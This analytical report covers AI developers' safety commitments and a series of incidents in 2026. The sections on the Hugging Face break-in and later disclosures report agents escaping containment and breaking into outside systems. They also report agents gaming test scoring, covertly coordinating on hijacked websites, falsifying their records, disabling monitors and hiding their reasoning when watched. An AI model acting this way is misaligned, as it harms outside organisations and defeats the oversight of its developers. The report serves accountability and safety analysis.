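Anthropic still makes a narrower promise, which applies only to models that cross the threshold for automated research. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish such a model, one rival has strong safeguards, and another has weak safeguards and is a month behind. The first condition fails because Anthropic is not far enough ahead,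 and the second fails because one rival's safeguards are weak. Its promise would not require a delay, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, still gives the revision some credit. Its reviewers think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not follow in practice. They welcome the Risk Reports but note that these rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

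That defence is partly fair, because a promise that everyone expects a company to break is worth little, and pretending otherwise would mislead lawmakers. But the original rule also put pressure on Anthropic's staff to finish the safeguards on time. Anthropic describes the published goals that replaced it as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic has made smaller changes, some strengthening its commitments and others weakening them. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed its promise of an unredacted copy of each Risk Report from all regular staff to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth.

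### What the other developers changed

OpenAI's first framework, which the company called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023), limited releases by risk rating. The company said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to release a model with a high level of dangerous capability if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI presents this wording as a stronger requirement in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

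This change was a smaller retreat than it appears. The old rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model that was dangerous without its filters could still be rated medium with them. Under the rewritten framework, OpenAI measures the capability first and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. How demanding that test is depends largely on how strictly OpenAI interprets "sufficiently".

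OpenAI also weakened its commitments more clearly by adding a clause about rivals. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to the world anyway, so its own safeguards would achieve less. To relax them, it must confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, the least careful developer could influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

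The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers. The old framework's most serious level of persuasion risk was a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, a reason the blogger thezvi called "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

An earlier OpenAI promise was easier to check because it specified an amount. In July 2023, the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to that share.

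Google's record on safety reports is mixed. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish a report with every significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, then published a short report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. OpenAI likewise released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases the company avoided the duty by classifying the release as one that did not need a report.

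In February 2025 Google also dropped its pledge not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Hassabis and a colleague explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

Meta's revision expanded its framework, at least on paper. The company's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework "more rigorous" and announces a safety report on Muse Spark, its new model.

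xAI was simply late. It published a draft in February 2025 that covered only future models, promised a final version within three months, and missed the deadline. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. The final framework appeared in August.

### What outside scorecards found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to gather evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight outside experts then graded the companies from A to F.

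Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek also received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people.

Google DeepMind had objected that its safety work went well beyond what the previous edition of the index captured. This is a reasonable complaint about any score based on public documents, although the questionnaire let companies fill the gaps. The grades also depend on what the experts consider adequate, and the Institute chose both the experts and the questions. The Institute is not a neutral observer either. In November, it and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).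 The index is more useful for comparing developers than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, held companies to a lower standard, their own promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. Nine more companies joined later. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into specific questions and searched the companies' public statements for answers.

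OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study gave credit only for what companies had disclosed, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company that scored zero left its weights unprotected or kept its defences secret, which it may have good reasons to do.

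There is even less public evidence about agents. Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that operated with very little human involvement.

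Some of the developers may have run tests without publishing them. Many agents also run on a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the companies that build these agents may rely on tests by the model's developer. But tests of a model in a chat window don't show what it will do when it has a company's passwords and a browser.

Anthropic's own reports have revealed at least one serious lapse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month period in which contractor chats lacked filters that Anthropic had promised to maintain. The company disclosed the gap in August 2026 and downgraded the verdict it had published in February. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger. Still, the episode shows how long a promised safeguard can be missing before anyone outside the company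 hears about it. Anthropic did keep its promise to report exceptions, though doing so did some damage to its reputation.

### Promises that cost something to keep

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. It released the model with the stricter safeguards its framework required in such cases. These included classifiers of a kind that, in Anthropic's earlier research, had increased the computation needed to run a model by about 24% and blocked a few harmless requests.

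Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the bigger danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters. That may be correct, but changing a standard just before having to meet it arouses suspicion.

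In July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users, could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company treated the agent as highly capable anyway and turned on the corresponding safeguards, accepting that they might interfere with legitimate biology questions.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Earlier that month, Techkoll, citing the Financial Times, had reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company held back on its own nine months after it stopped promising to do so, and shortly before its planned stock market listing.

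Anthropic's pause on general release is the best recent evidence that a developer will sometimes choose caution over revenue. But such a pause does not in itself limit what a company's agents do internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also chose the terms of the pause and can end it.

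In the autumn of 2026, Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. The company had begun working with them by November. It also met one of its published safety goals early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to try. The company declared success in October, after comparing the results itself.

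Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can confirm some of these choices, such as a delayed release, but they cannot easily find out how often a company faced a similar choice and decided the other way.

### The Paris Call

The newest joint pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the areas in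 which the signatories want immediate results.

Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call, and xAI is not listed as either a signatory or a non-signatory. All three had signed Trump's accord in September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House may give that accord legal force. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that China and the United States did not sign the Paris Call either, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

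For agents, the most useful promise is that developers will have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Developers also promise to disclose known risks, to monitor new capabilities in real time and to protect staff who report problems. Companies and governments agree to share information about serious incidents, including cases where people lose control of an AI system.

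The signatories did not agree on a level of risk at which a developer must use its shutdown mechanism. They left the details of the common framework for evaluating models to later work, and agreed only to explore whether they need a formal system for cooperating on incidents. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but each developer decides for itself when that is. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge lacks effective enforcement.

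The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, where Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law that would set such standards, so for now this promise adds little to what those companies must already do there.

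## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 show about a company policing itself?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past their containment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them cheat. OpenAI had chosen the test, built the containment and decided what to monitor. Until the models reached Hugging Face, it was also the organisation best placed to notice and stop them. In November, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which included a promise to share information about serious incidents like this one.

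Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself. On 26 August the company published a 37-page technical report, which gives most of the dates below, and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside investigators published their own study of the agents' behaviour the same day.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. |
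| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could go on. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared software service. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it, rebuilt it and closed the routes it had found. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. |
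| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems. |
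| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its involvement public. |

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Responders had worked out that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice.

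OpenAI did respond to the more serious problem it found on 5 July. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker. Two days later the tests were running again. Within about a day of the restart, agents got back on the internet by a route the repairs had not closed.

The alert of 19 July picked up agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems, which the company describes as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the incident.

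In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the 19 July alert, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the break-in. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face had already found and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, several days before OpenAI linked it to its own models.

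According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's responders first tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack data, so they used a freely downloadable model instead. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had tampered with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

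About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test. A rule that took effect only when a developer released a model would never have applied to the research model, which did most of the damage.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

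OpenAI says the people who saw the early signs were not the people running the response. A team noticed the message board in late May, but OpenAI writes that its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the outage in July. This explains only part of the failure. According to OpenAI's own timeline, responders identified the message board on 27 June, but the information apparently went no further.

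The test probably made the warnings easier to dismiss, because OpenAI had told the models to hack and signs of hacking could look like the test was working. In early July the company treated the trouble as a security fault in one piece of software, which it could repair before continuing. But the repair did not address the agents' tendency to pool what they had learned and look for another way out. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the break-in as mainly a security issue, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks.

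Staff may also have grown used to such behaviour. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", as does Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. But according to a letter to Altman from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), an OpenAI staff member told Time magazine that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

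OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the agents, but it was not running them on these tests. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. Before July they covered many training runs and most of the agents that wrote code for the company. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A page would also have achieved little if the staff who answered it had given the same advice as on 27 June.

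Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report from 29 September whose opening is reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that employees said OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved.

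The Times saw the emails but relied on unnamed employees for its account of what happened next. The published details do not show that the executives knew about the message board. Even so, the exchange shows the same pressure to skip precautions as in the two-developer example.

### What OpenAI changed and promised

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew what had happened. On 20 July it blocked all runs of the cybersecurity test, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

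OpenAI also changed how it runs tests. It removed the shared software service from the test environment. High-risk code written by models must now run in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network limits. Monitors must read the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

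Other measures were not yet in place in August. OpenAI said it was building a way to halt every test of a given kind across the company, and another to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also plans to train models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

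The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these changes because it requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The June alert was not false, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI decides which alerts count as severe, and its plan gives outsiders no say.

The new monitoring also depends on people and software being able to read a model's reasoning. Eight days after publishing its plan to rely more heavily on this safeguard, OpenAI released a model that weakened it, GPT-6 Astra. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office, the company itself described the model as "less monitorable" and disclosed signs that it hid its reasoning when aware of being watched.

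### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps in the first. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

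OpenAI first said, in its July statement, that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scoring to check whether they had found each answer legitimately. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any scores.

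The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small trials and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler tampering. Investigators inside and outside the company depend on these records to study an incident like this.

The terms of the review left out most of what would show whether OpenAI had policed itself well. The review covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This excluded both the sighting in late May and OpenAI's detection of the activity on 19 July. The investigators worked through seven agreed questions about the agents, one of which OpenAI had added. They agreed not to examine:

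- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its repairs

The investigation therefore covered the period when the decision was made to let the test continue on 27 June, but that decision was outside the questions it set out to answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the investigation's limits as more frightening than its findings.

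The investigators also could not run the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access, or retrieve data without asking OpenAI for it. The data was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that its analysis was deliberately false but was not confident of being able to tell. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the review, although METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report.

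METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent", and it was compared with no outside review, but it fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and it could do neither here. METR also acknowledged, as it had in its earlier report on the developers, that concern for its relations with them affected some of its drafting decisions.

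OpenAI says that its technical report concentrates on technical lessons and that the company is still reviewing how it responded to the early signals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. Neither report explains why people at OpenAI thought it was safe to continue in June or to restart in July.

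### How much credit OpenAI deserves

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later, although California officials have since said that state law did not require a report. OpenAI also published facts that its critics now use against it, including the sighting in May and the advice in June. A company intent on protecting itself could have described only a software flaw. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration but added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

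OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, Hugging Face said its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI promised further details in its first statement but did not commit to a full technical report until 24 July, after executives at other AI companies had demanded more information (Fortune, 2026).

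An earlier case, in which OpenAI agents took over a German website, also suggests that the company's openness had limits. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Two cases are not many, but in both OpenAI spoke publicly about its agents' behaviour after someone else had made part of the story public.

### The four conditions

OpenAI did badly at detecting the break-in. Hugging Face noticed it first, even though OpenAI held the transcripts of its own agents and Hugging Face could see only what was happening on its own servers. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which makes OpenAI's failure to contain them easier to excuse, but not its failure to notice the break-in for a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate.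 The argument that developers know their systems best holds only if they monitor what those systems do.

OpenAI did more about the problems it found after the incident than before it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The partial repairs of early July were a real response, but the company gave up only a few days of testing to make them. It made larger sacrifices, such as holding back its largest training run, after its agents had harmed another company. A developer that polices itself well would have to make some of those sacrifices in response to a warning alone.

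Outsiders could check what the agents did far better than what the managers did. OpenAI says the Safety and Security Committee on its nonprofit foundation's board oversaw the investigation, but its published account does not give the date when the committee first learned of the problem. Senator Blumenthal's office asked for that date and for any committee recommendations that the company had rejected. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour rather than management's decisions risk giving the company a defence. A decision by on-call staff is better evidence of whether OpenAI can police itself than the agents' messages are.

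So far, OpenAI's main penalties have been the cost of its own pause and repairs, and embarrassment. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's, had opened inquiries. Unlike METR, they can subpoena emails and testimony about what OpenAI's managers knew in June.

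## What do the other incident disclosures show, and what can they not show?

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three cases of its Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. Meta announced a similar case on 5 August 2026, and more followed in the autumn. The table lists the main incidents other than the one at Hugging Face. Delays run from the event to the first public account, and a dash means there is no reliable date.

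| Case | Event | Made public | Delay in days | Who found or reported it | Harm | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies use Anthropic's coding agent | Mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed | 13 November 2025 | About 60 | Anthropic | A few of about 30 targets breached | Yes |
| Claude Mythos escape test | Spring 2026 | By 10 April 2026 | – | The researcher running the test | None reported | Yes |
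| OpenAI model posts to GitHub | – | 20 July 2026 | – | OpenAI | None reported | Yes |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 91–120 for the earliest | Anthropic | Three organisations | Yes |
| Mythos 5 in a British government test | – | 4 August 2026 | – | UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised actions online | Yes, by the Institute |
| Break-in by a Meta model | – | 5 August 2026 | – | Meta | One outside company | Yes |
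| OpenAI agents take over a German website | From late May 2026 | 4 September 2026 | About 100 | Outside researchers | The site's operator | No |
| OpenAI agents post on other websites | May–July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 40–131 | Outside researchers | Owners of small sites | No |
| Fourth case involving Claude | – | By 10 September 2026 | – | Anthropic | Unauthorised access to outside systems | Yes |
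| OpenAI agents interfere with monitoring | – | Early October 2026 | – | OpenAI | None reported outside OpenAI | Yes |
| A researcher's agent enters WorkOS | 25 October 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 8 | WorkOS | WorkOS and its customers | Yes, by the victim |
| An autonomous agent targets Perplexity | – | December 2026 | – | Perplexity | Two other companies | Yes, by a target |

"Voluntary" here means the organisation was the first to announce the case. According to Mission Local, California's frontier AI law did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the German case.

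### What happened

The earliest case was one of misuse, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people making only a few decisions. The agent was doing what its users wanted, so tighter containment during tests would not have helped. Anthropic caught the campaign by monitoring customer accounts, which a developer can do only for models that run on servers it controls.

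In the spring of 2026, an Anthropic researcher told an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated computer and send a message. The model did so, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The model also went beyond its instructions by publishing details of the escape online.

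OpenAI had a smaller incident before the Hugging Face announcement. KQED reports that on 20 July the company disclosed it had paused a pre-release model that got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of any of these cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The models mostly treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. One model got into a database of several hundred rows at a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published harmful software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One of those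 systems was at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which understated the models' part in them. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

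A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a badly configured network could not explain that case.

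Meta said that its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The incidents were similar because they trace back to one supplier, Irregular. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that the firm was behind tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real systems. Irregular attributed the incidents to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and would not say whether other clients had also had it, so other developers may have had the same accident without announcing it.

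### The German website

OpenAI kept quiet about the German case for weeks. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that the company's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for programmers, starting in late May. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had permission only to read the site, but they found a way to write on it and swapped tips on cheating in their tests and avoiding detection. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

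Outside researchers found the messages in late August. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Their sources also said that OpenAI investigators who wanted to look more widely met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The next day it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

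That argument has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a website full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly. But OpenAI didn't need a standard to contact the people affected. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, said the company had not been in touch and that the site's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases. One of them says the company refused to answer, Nolan reports.

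Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites. The researchers who had uncovered the German case counted 23 more, and a researcher at CivAI, a nonprofit, counted 18. The sites included a chemistry site set up by a high school teacher and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. A volunteer group counted at least 14, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of the finds were small and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI said its own wider review had found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in.

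### Disclosures from September to December

In September, Anthropic revealed a fourth case of a Claude model getting into outside systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The OpenAI disclosure matters even without an outside victim, because a developer will struggle to count incidents if its agents can switch off the monitors.

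Two later cases became public because a target disclosed them. WorkOS, which sells software to developers, noticed an unusual number of database queries on 30 October and published a notice on 2 November. Four days later it said that a security researcher had come forward to explain that an agent had escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent looking for the company's cloud credentials. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

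Victims cannot be relied on to notice break-ins, though. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations its models had broken into before July, and neither had noticed.

### Why the number of disclosures does not measure safety

Suppose a company has 20 incidents in a year, detects half of them and discloses 40% of those, so the public hears of 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4. A second company has 5 incidents, detects 80% of them and discloses all that it detects, so the public hears of 5 × 0.8 × 1 = 4. The two companies look equally safe, although the first had four times as many incidents. If the first company disclosed only 10% of what it detected, the public would hear of one incident, and the second company would look four times worse despite disclosing everything it detected.

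Better monitoring can also make a company look more dangerous. If the first company detected all 20 incidents and still disclosed 40% of them, its public cases would double from 4 to 8 even though its agents behaved the same way.

To estimate the number of incidents from disclosures, an outsider would need to know how many incidents the company detects and how many of those it discloses. Anthropic came closest to providing this information. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. But the review covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, not the agents that write Anthropic's code. The fourth case came six weeks later.

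The number of incidents at OpenAI is in dispute. California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing and then withheld details of the "full universe of incidents", according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI has publicly described far fewer. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the alleged incidents were trivial.

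Public databases also contain errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. It has at least two entries for the German website incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to the spring of 2024. Both dates are wrong, so anyone counting entries would count one incident twice and place it in the wrong years.

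In late July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers as companies that had disclosed no such events. Meta disclosed one within about two weeks, so being on the list meant little. The table shows no later disclosures from the others. They may have had no incidents, missed them or decided not to mention them, and outsiders can't tell which. Google could help them tell by publishing how many test runs it had searched, what it had searched for and what it had found.

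### Is the behaviour confined to one company?

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, but OpenAI is defending a lawsuit and has an obvious reason to say so. Experiments are better evidence because researchers can count every attempt to cheat instead of relying on companies to disclose them.

Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* and registered the designs in advance. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

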